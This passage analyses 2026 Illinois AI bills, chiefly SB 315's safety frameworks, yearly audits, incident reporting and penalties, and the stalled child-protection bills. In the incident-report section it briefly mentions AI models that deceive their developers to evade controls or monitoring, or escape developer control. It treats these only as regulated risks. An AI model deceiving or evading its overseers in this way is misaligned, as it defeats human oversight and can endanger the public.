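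The package included some narrower rights to sue. Under Ventura's SB 317, consumers could sue a company if they suffered damages because it failed to tell them they were dealing with a chatbot, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura legislation requiring human interaction transparency for AI chatbots*. SB 316, on companion chatbots, also had a right to sue and a clause that preserved product liability claims. NetChoice objected to both, and said the clause would expose companies to unlimited liability for behavior that no developer could foresee.

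## SB 3261 and HB 4705, the safety bills with child protection

SB 3261 and HB 4705 would have required companies to publish plans for avoiding harm, follow those plans and report serious incidents. They were mainly about prevention, while the liability bills dealt with who pays after an AI system has hurt someone. Representative Daniel Didech filed HB 4705 on January 29, 2026, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3261 on February 3. Both bills are titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* and have the same definitions and main duties. Neither passed, and SB 315, the safety bill that did, left out their duties to protect children.

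### Who would have needed a plan

The bills covered large frontier developers, defined in nearly the same way as in SB 315, and large chatbot providers. A chatbot provider needed only $25 million in yearly revenue to qualify, but its chatbot also had to have at least a million monthly users and be likely to attract minors. A company like OpenAI could fall into both categories.

Each company would have had to publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan." A frontier developer would have had to explain in its plan how it decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights from theft. The plan would also have had to cover models the developer uses internally, including any that help with AI research in a way that could make a catastrophe more likely.

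For catastrophic risks, the bills required more than disclosure. The developer's plan had to be good enough to prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if carried out successfully, and the developer could not use or deploy a model that posed such a risk. New York's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Hochul's rewrite removed it, and California's SB 53 has none. Didech and Edly-Allen were trying to bring back one of the strictest rules that the other two states had considered. The bills did not define "unreasonable", so developers would have had to guess how a court would interpret it.

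The child protection rules were weaker. The bills required a chatbot provider to describe in detail how it assesses and reduces risks to minors, and to publish a summary of its assessments whenever it put a new model into its chatbot. But they didn't ban the release of a chatbot that endangered children, or require the provider's measures to be adequate, so a provider could have complied by describing minimal measures in detail.

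### Harm to a child

Under the bills, a chatbot poses a child safety risk if it might foreseeably treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Coaching a teenager through a suicide would presumably qualify. An honest mistake about the dose of a medicine probably wouldn't, because a person who made it would be at worst careless, not reckless.

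If a minor died or suffered a physical injury because of such a risk, the provider had 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the attorney general. The provider did not have to report severe emotional distress alone.

The definition of "child safety risk" has a serious gap because it covers only a frontier developer's own model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Read literally, it leaves out a companion app that runs on someone else's model, even if the app has millions of teenage users. The app's owner would still have had to write a child protection plan, but the plan would have had no "child safety risk" to address. The $25 million threshold suggests that the drafters meant to include such apps. An amendment could have fixed this, but the attorney general probably couldn't have, because the bills allowed updates by rule only to the definitions of frontier models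 and the companies covered.

Munis wrote in Fortune that SB 3261 would hold developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, death or bodily injury. The bill's text doesn't support this claim. It includes those harms in its definition of a risk, but the penalties are for breaking the bill's rules.

If a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to hurt himself and he did, the provider would owe nothing under SB 3261 as long as it had published a plan, followed it, told the truth about it and reported the injury on time. If it didn't report the injury, the attorney general could sue for up to $50,000, none of which would go to the family. The family could still sue under ordinary tort law, where any failure by the provider to follow its plan might help show negligence. SB 3261 mostly left existing liability law unchanged, so it was not really the opposite of OpenAI's liability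 shield, although Fortune's account implies that it was.

### Audits and penalties

A large frontier developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its plan. The auditor would also have judged whether the developer's redactions were reasonable and whether any of its statements might be misleading.

The auditor would also have had to list any parts of the plan that were too unclear to check. This would have discouraged the vagueness that SB 3444 rewarded, where a developer was safer if it promised less. But the public would not have seen the audit report, which the developer would only have had to keep for five years and show to the attorney general on request.

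Under HB 4705, a chatbot company needed an auditor only if it was also a large frontier developer. The audit then covered its "public safety plan". The bills don't define that shorter phrase, so it is unclear whether it includes the child protection half. Transformer's description of the bill as requiring a child safety plan "audited by third parties" is therefore only partly right.

The bills set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for chatbot providers, and only the attorney general could collect them. Smaller frontier developers also had to report critical safety incidents, but faced no penalty if they didn't.

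### Supporters and critics

Didech told the House hearing that his bill would "break new ground in three important ways", according to The Center Square. He named child safety requirements for chatbots, whistleblower protections and independent audits. The whistleblower claim was exaggerated, since SB 53 already protected employees who work on safety risks. But HB 4705 would have covered all employees of frontier developers and large chatbot providers.

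The Secure AI Project supported HB 4705, and Anthropic supported both versions. Anthropic did so even though the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk could in principle have stopped the company from releasing a product. Companies often endorse a bill while hoping to change parts of it, so Anthropic may not have wanted every clause.

Edly-Allen presented SB 3261 at the Senate hearing on April 9, along with SB 3262, which would have restricted certain features for minors unless an adult gave permission, as Cutinello reported. At the hearings she argued that government had failed to deal with social media and must not repeat the mistake with AI, according to Schweikert. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) lists seven co-sponsors by the end of February, including Sue Rezin, the Republican behind one of the chatbot liability bills.

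Most of the reported objections were to the AI bills as a group. On the day of the Senate hearing, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) complained of vague definitions and overly broad requirements that could raise constitutional concerns. Some of this criticism applies to SB 3261. It would be hard to decide whether a chatbot's behavior would have been "reckless" in a human, since recklessness depends on what a person knows.

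TechNet's warning about a patchwork of state laws applies less well, because SB 3261 let the attorney general accept compliance with another state's law in place of a provision of the Illinois bill if that law was substantially equivalent or more protective against catastrophic risk. Companies would still have been subject to the audits and the deployment ban, which had no equivalent in California or New York, but they could have avoided some duplicate paperwork.

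News reports from the hearings name no organization that opposed SB 3261 or HB 4705 specifically. The witness slips may show more opposition. OpenAI's position on the two bills is unclear.

### Which bill became SB 315?

Transformer has called SB 315 a continuation of SB 3261, which is fair politically. Edly-Allen sponsored both bills, and Didech, who wrote the House version of SB 3261, introduced SB 315 in the House, according to Emanuel Chris Welch's *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*.

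The text of SB 315 closely follows SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), rather than SB 3261. Edly-Allen filed SB 3312, a milder bill, on the same day as SB 3261. SB 315 has the same title as SB 3312 and requires a safety framework on the same ten subjects, in the same order and almost the same words. Both bills have developers report incidents to the same emergency management agency.

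SB 3312 was modeled on California's law, and its clause on when developers may follow federal reporting rules instead still mentions reporting to "the State of California". Representative Kimberly Du Buclet's HB 4799, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, is nearly identical and contains the same mistake, but its reports go to the attorney general. The *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on May 11, includes the clause with "Illinois" in place of "California".

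| | SB 3261 and HB 4705 | SB 3312 | SB 315 as amended on May 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection plans and reports of injuries to minors | Yes | No | No |
| Models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk | Banned from use and release | No ban | No ban |
| Content of the safety plan or framework | Detailed, and good enough to prevent unreasonable risk | Describes the developer's approach | Describes the developer's approach |
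| Yearly outside audits | Yes, with a private report | No | Yes, with a redacted public report |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Updates to key definitions | Attorney general can make them by rule | State technology department recommends them | Emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law |
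| Whistleblower rules | Cover all employees | None | Mainly cover employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, or $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| ILCompute | No | Yes | No |

SB 315 is best described as SB 3312 with audits and several New York provisions added. Audits are the main feature it shares with SB 3261 but not with SB 3312, though its wording differs from SB 3261's. Publishing a redacted audit report was part of an early draft of New York's RAISE Act, and SB 315's 72-hour deadline and $3 million penalty match the final New York law.

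SB 315 dropped ILCompute, a plan for a public cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of Illinois. SB 3312 would only have set up a group of 16 academics, labor representatives, advocates and technology experts to design the cluster and estimate its cost by January 2028, and even that depended on the legislature providing the money. Nobody has publicly explained why SB 315 left it out. The plan had little to do with regulating developers, and the bill may have been easier to pass without a spending project.

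Whether the Illinois bill, SB 315, became weaker depends on which earlier bill it is compared with. It is clearly weaker than SB 3261 on children and on the release of dangerous models, although it has a faster reporting deadline and more public audits. It is stricter than SB 3312 in nearly every way that matters. Edly-Allen filed SB 3261 and SB 3312 on the same day, so there is no more reason to treat one as her original proposal than the other. She may have seen SB 3312 as a fallback from the start, but there is no record of her saying so.

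### "Recommendations and red lines"

Edly-Allen told Moore she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged during negotiations. Moore doesn't report whose red lines they were or which parts of SB 3261 crossed them, and the public record doesn't settle either question.

OpenAI may well have pushed to leave out the child protection duties and the deployment ban. It took part in the talks, wanted states to pass matching laws and endorsed SB 315 within days of the amendment. The California and New York frontier laws that it held up as models had no counterpart to either provision. But OpenAI also accepted audits, which those laws don't require either, so the wish for matching laws can't fully explain its position.

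Anthropic also took part. It had just publicly endorsed the child protection duties, so it probably didn't insist on removing them, though it may have objected privately to other provisions.

The red lines may not have come from companies. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that requests or recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans shaped later amendments to SB 315. That list doesn't cover the earlier decision to abandon SB 3261, but it shows how many parties had a say. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab who was not involved in the talks, told Schweikert that SB 315 built on approaches that lawmakers thought were "politically achievable".

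Another possible explanation for the loss of the child protection duties is that Senate Democrats, who were preparing a package of eight bills, wanted one bill for catastrophes and another for chatbots. This doesn't explain the loss of the deployment ban, which was about catastrophes. The ban was also the provision in SB 3261 that frontier developers had the strongest commercial reason to oppose.

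### What happened to the child protection duties

The version of SB 315 that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, still has no rules about children. It keeps audits and whistleblower protections, two of the three innovations that Didech had listed at the House hearing.

SB 316, on companion chatbots, was the closest substitute in the package. It required developers to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Bipartisan AI safety privacy bills await action in Illinois House*. Senator Erica Harriss, a Republican, said it showed that "protecting kids in today's digital age still matters". But SB 316 seems to have developed from SB 3384, a separate bill on self-harm that its sponsor, Laura Ellman, presented in April.

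SB 316 and SB 3261 overlapped only in part. SB 316 dealt with how a chatbot responds when a user is in danger, while SB 3261 dealt with what a company tells the public and the attorney general. SB 316 applied to AI companions, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs. Apart from its drafting gap, SB 3261 covered any sufficiently popular chatbot that minors were likely to use.

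### Where the bills ended up

None of the four safety bills that preceded SB 315 received a vote in either chamber. HB 4705 went back to the House Rules Committee when it missed its March deadline, and the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) shows only changes to its list of co-sponsors after that. Ten co-sponsors joined in May, three days before Edly-Allen filed her amendment to SB 315, so the House bill was gaining support as the Senate settled on a different text. HB 4799 never left the Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026).

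SB 3312 returned to the Senate Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). It had ten co-sponsors. The last joined on May 14, when most of the bill's text was already moving through the Senate as SB 315. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists SB 3261 as still waiting on May 15 with the same May 22 deadline, so that bill almost certainly returned to the Assignments Committee on May 22 too.

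## SB 315, the frontier safety law that passed

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law after the liability bills and the earlier safety bills had stalled. It started as a shell bill about predatory lending. The original text, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025), would have added a second "the" before the name of the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act. Sixteen months later the bill was 55 pages long, but only the first 23 are about AI. Most of the rest reprints the list of exemptions in the state's public records law, because the bill adds one.

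Most of SB 315's duties apply from January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a blog from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Dougherty gave 2028 as the start of the whole law, but that date is right only for the framework and audit duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | Large frontier developers | 2027 |
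| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous channel | 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | 2028 |
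| Hire an outside auditor every year | Large frontier developers | 2028 |

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Under the enrolled text (the final version that both chambers passed), the framework describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, its safeguards, and its use of outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

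Like California's law, the Act sets no standard for the framework's content, so a developer can comply with a weak one. But a developer that promises a test and then skips it breaks state law. Until California's law took effect in January 2026, companies could mostly drop such promises without legal consequences.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The developer has to state the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and give people a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can put all this in the system card or model card that AI companies already tend to publish with a new model. The risk summaries must be machine-readable,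 a requirement that WSGR Data Advisor found in neither the California nor the New York law.

Because the two requirements start on different dates, reports in 2027 must summarize assessments the company made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. This should matter little, since California already requires large developers to have a framework.

### The yearly audit

From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them.

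The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

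The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and make recommendations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, which it also sends to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the agency that administers the Act.

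These audits are less demanding than Crowell & Moring suggests when it describes them as examining a model's risks and safeguards. If a company's framework promises three tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor has to check whether the company ran them, but not whether three were enough. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. He wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

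### Incident reports

The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

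The deception category is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, so a developer doesn't have to report each time such a test does so.

A developer must report an incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, so the public will mostly learn about incidents from anonymized information in the agency's yearly report, which is first due by January 1, 2029.

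At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech said that the harms the bill addresses were not theoretical. According to Dougherty, he pointed to "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and to the use of AI systems in an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility. These are poor examples of what SB 315 covers. The only weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so a shooter who got ideas from a chatbot would normally fall outside it. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and only if the potential harm is large enough to be a catastrophic risk. (Dougherty's article puts the threshold for property damage at $1 million, but it is $1 billion.)

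### Internal use and whistleblowers

AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, and a transparency report comes too late to reveal any danger from that use. Large developers must therefore send the agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and put in writing.

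The whistleblower section protects "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the disclosure every month, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a disclosure doesn't receive it.

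An engineer who finds a problem outside her own job isn't a covered employee. But SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Crowell & Moring writes that the protections extend to contractors and affiliates, but the AI provisions mention only employees.

The Act's public records exemption for employees' reports cites the wrong section. It covers reports "made under Section 30," but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 has nothing to do with reports. A court would probably apply the intended meaning, though whistleblowers might not want to rely on that.

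### Penalties and lawsuits

Only the attorney general can seek the Act's main penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of yearly revenue. The penalties apply to a large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required document or incident report, fails to get an audit or makes a misleading statement about risk. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they don't face these penalties.

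The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation, but it doesn't limit their rights under other laws. This is its main difference from SB 3444, the liability shield. In the invented case of Lakeside, the developer whose carelessly adjusted model helped attackers kill 120 people, SB 315 would still let the victims' families sue for negligence. If Lakeside had promised a retest in its framework and never run it, the attorney general could also seek a penalty, and the families could use the broken promise as evidence.

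### Ten days of amendments

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first AI version of SB 315 on May 11, and the Senate passed a revised version on May 21. LegiScan lists four Senate amendments, all hers, and no House amendments. The table compares the first amendment, from the Illinois General Assembly, with the enrolled text. "Stronger" means stricter for developers or their auditors.

| Subject | Amendment of May 11 | Enrolled text | Change |
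|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | No delay beyond the law's own start | January 1, 2028 | Weaker |
| Start of the audit duty | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | Weaker |
| Auditor's findings | Detailed assessment of steps to comply, with any noncompliance found | Whether the developer substantially complied, with material deviations | Weaker |
| Auditor's competence | Must follow best practices | Must also follow accepted auditing standards, show competence and have experience working with frontier safety experts | Stronger |
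| Auditor's independence | The word "independent" | No financial interests, no pay tied to results, and disclosure of conflicts | Stronger |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All reasonably necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | Clearer |
| Publishing the audit report | No deadline | Within 30 days, with a summary | Stronger |
| State access to the audit report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions also for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | Weaker |
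| Exemptions from public records requests | Incident reports and internal-use assessments | Also unredacted audit reports, auditors' papers and whistleblower reports | Weaker |
| Main penalties | $1 million, then $3 million | The same | None |
| Private lawsuits over violations | Not mentioned | The Act creates no right to sue | Clearer |
| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Yearly statement, a share of the state's costs, and fines of $1,000 a day | Stronger |
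| Federal equivalence | Could replace the incident reporting rules | Could replace the whole Act, but only if the federal rule requires similar audits | Weaker in scope, stronger in its conditions |
| Local rules | Not mentioned | Only the state may regulate frontier models | Weaker |
| State's first yearly report | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 | Weaker |

Nearly all of these changes came in the second amendment, which Edly-Allen filed on May 19. Schweikert reported that the amendments also added some requirements to the framework, but the framework covers the same ten subjects in both texts.

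The new wording could substantially change what auditors report. If a company promised to finish a test before release but finished it two days late, the May 11 text would have required an auditor who noticed to report noncompliance. Under the final text, the auditor could decide that the delay wasn't material and leave it out. One reasonable argument for the change is that a long list of trivial lapses can make a serious one easy to miss. But the company pays the auditor, and the word "material" gives a friendly auditor some room to be lenient.

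The change to the redaction rule also limited what the state can see. Under the May 11 text, the attorney general could have requested the audit report and read the company's trade secrets in it. Now the company may redact them, even in the state's copy. The Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public records requests, which suggests that the state may still obtain a full report in some cases, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the attorney general would need grounds to sue, and those grounds might be in the redacted passages.

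The rules on auditors, by contrast, clearly improved. The May 11 text would have let a company hire almost anybody as its auditor, including a firm it partly owned. The final text doesn't define "financial interest," so it is still unclear whether an auditor may sell the same company other services. It also requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but doesn't require those experts to work on the audit.

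The disclosure statement lists the company's names, offices, contact people and major owners. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one must name only those with at least 50 percent. Most public companies have no such owner, so they will disclose little about their ownership. The fees may matter more, because they let the agency run the program without relying entirely on the state budget.

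Federal equivalence lets a company follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois one. The May 11 version would have allowed this only for incident reporting, as California and New York do. The final version lets a company follow a designated federal rule instead of the entire Act, but the rule must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. Those audits would also have to cover incident reporting, which the state's own audits don't have to do. A company that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates the Illinois Act.

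A clause in SB 315 stops cities from regulating frontier models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it too broadly, as prohibiting local governments from regulating AI. The clause would keep Chicago from setting its own audit requirements for these models, but it doesn't mention city rules on matters such as how police use facial recognition.

The second amendment contained two provisions that the enrolled text omits. One would have banned local rules about disclosing the use of AI in commercial messages to consumers. Under the other, a model's original developer would not have counted as the frontier developer of a version modified by someone else. This would have mattered most to companies that let anyone download and change their models. Without it, the Act leaves unclear who is responsible for a modified version.

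### Who asked for the changes

The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans all asked for changes, but Schweikert didn't report which changes each one requested.

Some guesses about who wanted each change have more support than others. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained on May 13 that the audit rules were unclear, and six days later Edly-Allen filed much more detailed ones. The agency had an obvious interest in the fees and probably in more time to prepare. The confidentiality provisions favor developers, and Anthropic is the only developer among the four parties, but a security agency might also worry about holding trade secrets and details of how to attack a model. The delay to 2028 would have suited almost everyone except perhaps the Secure AI Project.

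OpenAI is not on the list, although it took part in the earlier negotiations. It may have been satisfied with the May 11 text or have made its requests before then.

### The dispute over audits

The audits were the most contested part of the bill. In committee on May 13, Curran said he saw nothing in it that would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. He was right about the text at the time. Later rules on competence would disqualify most people, and Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor on May 27.

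The new rules, which Edly-Allen filed on May 19, did not satisfy TechNet. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee the next day that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certifications. This is partly true. An auditor can easily check whether a company published its framework or ran a test it had promised, but will find it much harder to decide whether the company "substantially complied" with a promise to take appropriate precautions. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but those standards were developed mainly for company accounts. But much of the vagueness will come from the companies, since they write the frameworks, and a company that wants a predictable audit can make its commitments precise.

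In Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Didech said House legal staff and the working group on AI had looked into whether anyone could do the work. They found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms with the necessary abilities, so they were "comfortable keeping it in the bill." Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures but may know little about frontier models, while specialist firms may understand the models but have little experience with such checks. Either could hire the expertise it lacks, and the delay gave them about 18 months from the signing to do so.

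Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups that have few lawyers or none. But the law requires audits only of large frontier developers, which have over $500 million in revenue and can afford lawyers.

Kudon's better argument was about which companies the law might cover in the future. He told Schweikert that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in an industry growing this fast, and that smaller companies could become frontier developers by adapting other companies' models. The Act counts the computing power from a model's original training and from any later changes, so a startup that slightly modified a very large open model might qualify. Without $500 million in revenue, it would have only the lighter duties. The number of models above the computing threshold will also rise, to about 30 by 2027 and more than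 200 by 2030, according to projections cited by Crowell & Moring. If the law comes to cover more companies than legislators want, they can raise the thresholds, and the agency can recommend this in its yearly report.

Kudon also complained that Illinois had departed from the plan for three states to follow the same framework. The audits make Illinois's law different from the other two, but they don't conflict with them. New York's legislators dropped the audit requirement before they passed the RAISE Act, although Dougherty's article claims that the state requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

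Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought the law, if anything, required too little. In a statement to Schweikert, he called many of its requirements modest compared with the scale of the technology, at a time when companies seem unable to reliably predict or control their own systems. He saw transparency, testing and audits as "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability," and worried most that a modest baseline could become the permanent norm. Duball and White (2026) wrote in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that the bill might be the most stringent of its kind in any state. It can be both modest and the most stringent, because the other states' laws do not require audits.

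### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI had backed SB 3444 in April but disowned that bill's liability shield around the time SB 315 appeared. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country." In its testimony, OpenAI again stressed a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. After the House vote, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said Illinois lawmakers had "set a new standard" and that he hoped other states and the federal government would build on it.

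Both companies could support the law without taking on much new burden. They already had to publish frameworks in California, and New York's similar rules were about to take effect. On the day the House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. A compliance audit adds some expense and risk of embarrassment, but it can't by itself stop a model release. The companies may also have hoped that harmonized state laws would reduce the demand for stricter ones or eventually lead Congress to adopt something similar.

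Their support may still have been sincere. Anthropic had endorsed SB 3261, which included child protection duties and a ban on releasing dangerous models, and it could have opposed the audits in SB 315, as TechNet did. OpenAI accepted audits that its plan for matching state laws didn't include.

### The votes and the signing

The Senate Executive Committee approved the first amendment 13 to 0 on May 13 and the second by the same margin a week later. The full Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21. All five opponents were Republicans, according to Dougherty, but other Republicans co-sponsored it, including Sue Rezin, who had sponsored her own chatbot liability bill.

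Didech replaced Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch as the main House sponsor on the day the bill arrived in the House. On May 25, members voted 66 to 29 to suspend a House rule, the only contested House vote in LegiScan's record of the bill. The House Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 the next day, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Didech immediately filed a motion to reconsider the vote, then withdrew it two days later, which completed the bill's passage. Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader, was one of the bill's chief House co-sponsors.

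Governor JB Pritzker said on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing the bill. CBS News reported in *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* that when he signed it on July 6, he called AI "the single most significant technological innovation and development of the modern age." Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois together have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market. A developer could in theory avoid the three states' rules by keeping a model out of all of them, but it would lose a large share of its customers.

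### After the signing

Supporters were already discussing further legislation at the signing. Wisor suggested outside risk evaluations, and Didech said lawmakers would need to look at AI's risks to public safety in medical care and education.

The more immediate uncertainty was about the federal government. President Trump's order of December 2025 directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that the commission had yet to act, and doubted that it could override state laws without clear authority from Congress. On June 2, Trump signed another order, which gave federal agencies a larger role in managing the risks of advanced AI but relied on voluntary cooperation from companies. WSGR Data Advisor said in July that the administration had not challenged the California or New York law,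 but that the Illinois law might be more open to challenge because of the audits.

The June order didn't say how much computing power makes a model a frontier model. According to Crowell & Moring, it left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A voluntary federal program of this kind probably can't replace the Illinois Act, because the state can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits. If federal agencies issued binding rules with comparable audits and incident reports, a company could ask to follow those instead. Until then, the Illinois duties apply on schedule, and large frontier developers must file their first disclosure statements by January 1, 2027.

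## The privacy, chatbot and consumer bills

SB 315 was one of eight bills that Senate Democrats presented on May 13. The other seven were narrower. Their announcement listed SB 318, on ticket bots; SB 415, on students' biometric data; and SB 316, 317, 340, 343 and 416. Senator Bill Cunningham told Schweikert that the package came partly out of the April hearings and that lawmakers had modeled much of it on laws in California and New York.

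The Senate passed all eight bills on May 21, according to a later statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. Of the seven covered here, only SB 318 definitely became law.

| Bill | Subject | Senate committee | Full Senate | House | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 316 | Companion chatbots | Unanimous | Passed | Probably stalled | No signing reported |
| SB 317 | Customer service chatbots | Unanimous | Passed | No passage reported | No signing reported |
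| SB 318 | Ticket bots | 13 to 0 | 57 to 0 | Passed 117 to 0 | Signed June 25 |
| SB 340 | Consumer data | 9 to 4, then 12 to 1 after changes | 54 to 3 | Back to Rules Committee on May 31, with no floor vote | Never reached him |
| SB 343 | Coordinated rents | 9 to 4 | 34 to 21 | Stalled after reaching committee | Never reached him |
| SB 415 | Biometric data in schools | Unanimous | Passed | No passage reported | No signing reported |
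| SB 416 | AI in grading | Unanimous | Passed | No passage reported | No signing reported |

The evidence on whether SB 316 passed is indirect. In June, Duball and White reviewed the AI and privacy bills that had passed in three states, and SB 315 was the only Illinois bill they named. Their list was incomplete, since it left out SB 318. But they covered new rules on AI companions in Connecticut and New York, so they would probably have mentioned an Illinois law on the same subject. This reasoning is weaker for SB 317 and the two school bills, which were further from their topic.

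### The ticket law

SB 318, sponsored by Senator Steve Stadelman of Rockford, bans using bots to buy up event tickets. Venues and ticket sellers must report violations to the attorney general. LegiScan's *IL SB0318* shows that the House made the reporting duty slightly stricter by removing the word "known" before "violation". The House also made any breach of the law an unlawful practice under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

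As Senator Steve Stadelman presented it, the ticket bill would have required venues and ticket issuers to disclose how many tickets they were holding back, but that requirement was dropped. One of his early summaries, *Stadelman leads legislation that protects ticket buyers*, included a complaint about "hidden ticket inventory". His next summary, *Stadelman champions bill to give fans a fair shot at tickets*, repeated the sentence without that complaint. The House later removed all the bill's changes to the state's ticket resale law. Venues and ticket companies had an obvious interest in removing the disclosure requirement, but there is no public record of who asked for its removal.

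SB 318 has little to do with AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 318* (2026), the first version of the text, defines a bot as automated software that performs repetitive tasks and imitates human activity online. A script with no AI that imitates a person repeatedly clicking through a checkout page would qualify. Pritzker signed the bill and a ban on hidden fees as part of a set of consumer protection measures, according to WGLT's *Illinois lawmakers crack down on junk fees, bots in online ticket sales* (2026).

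### Rents

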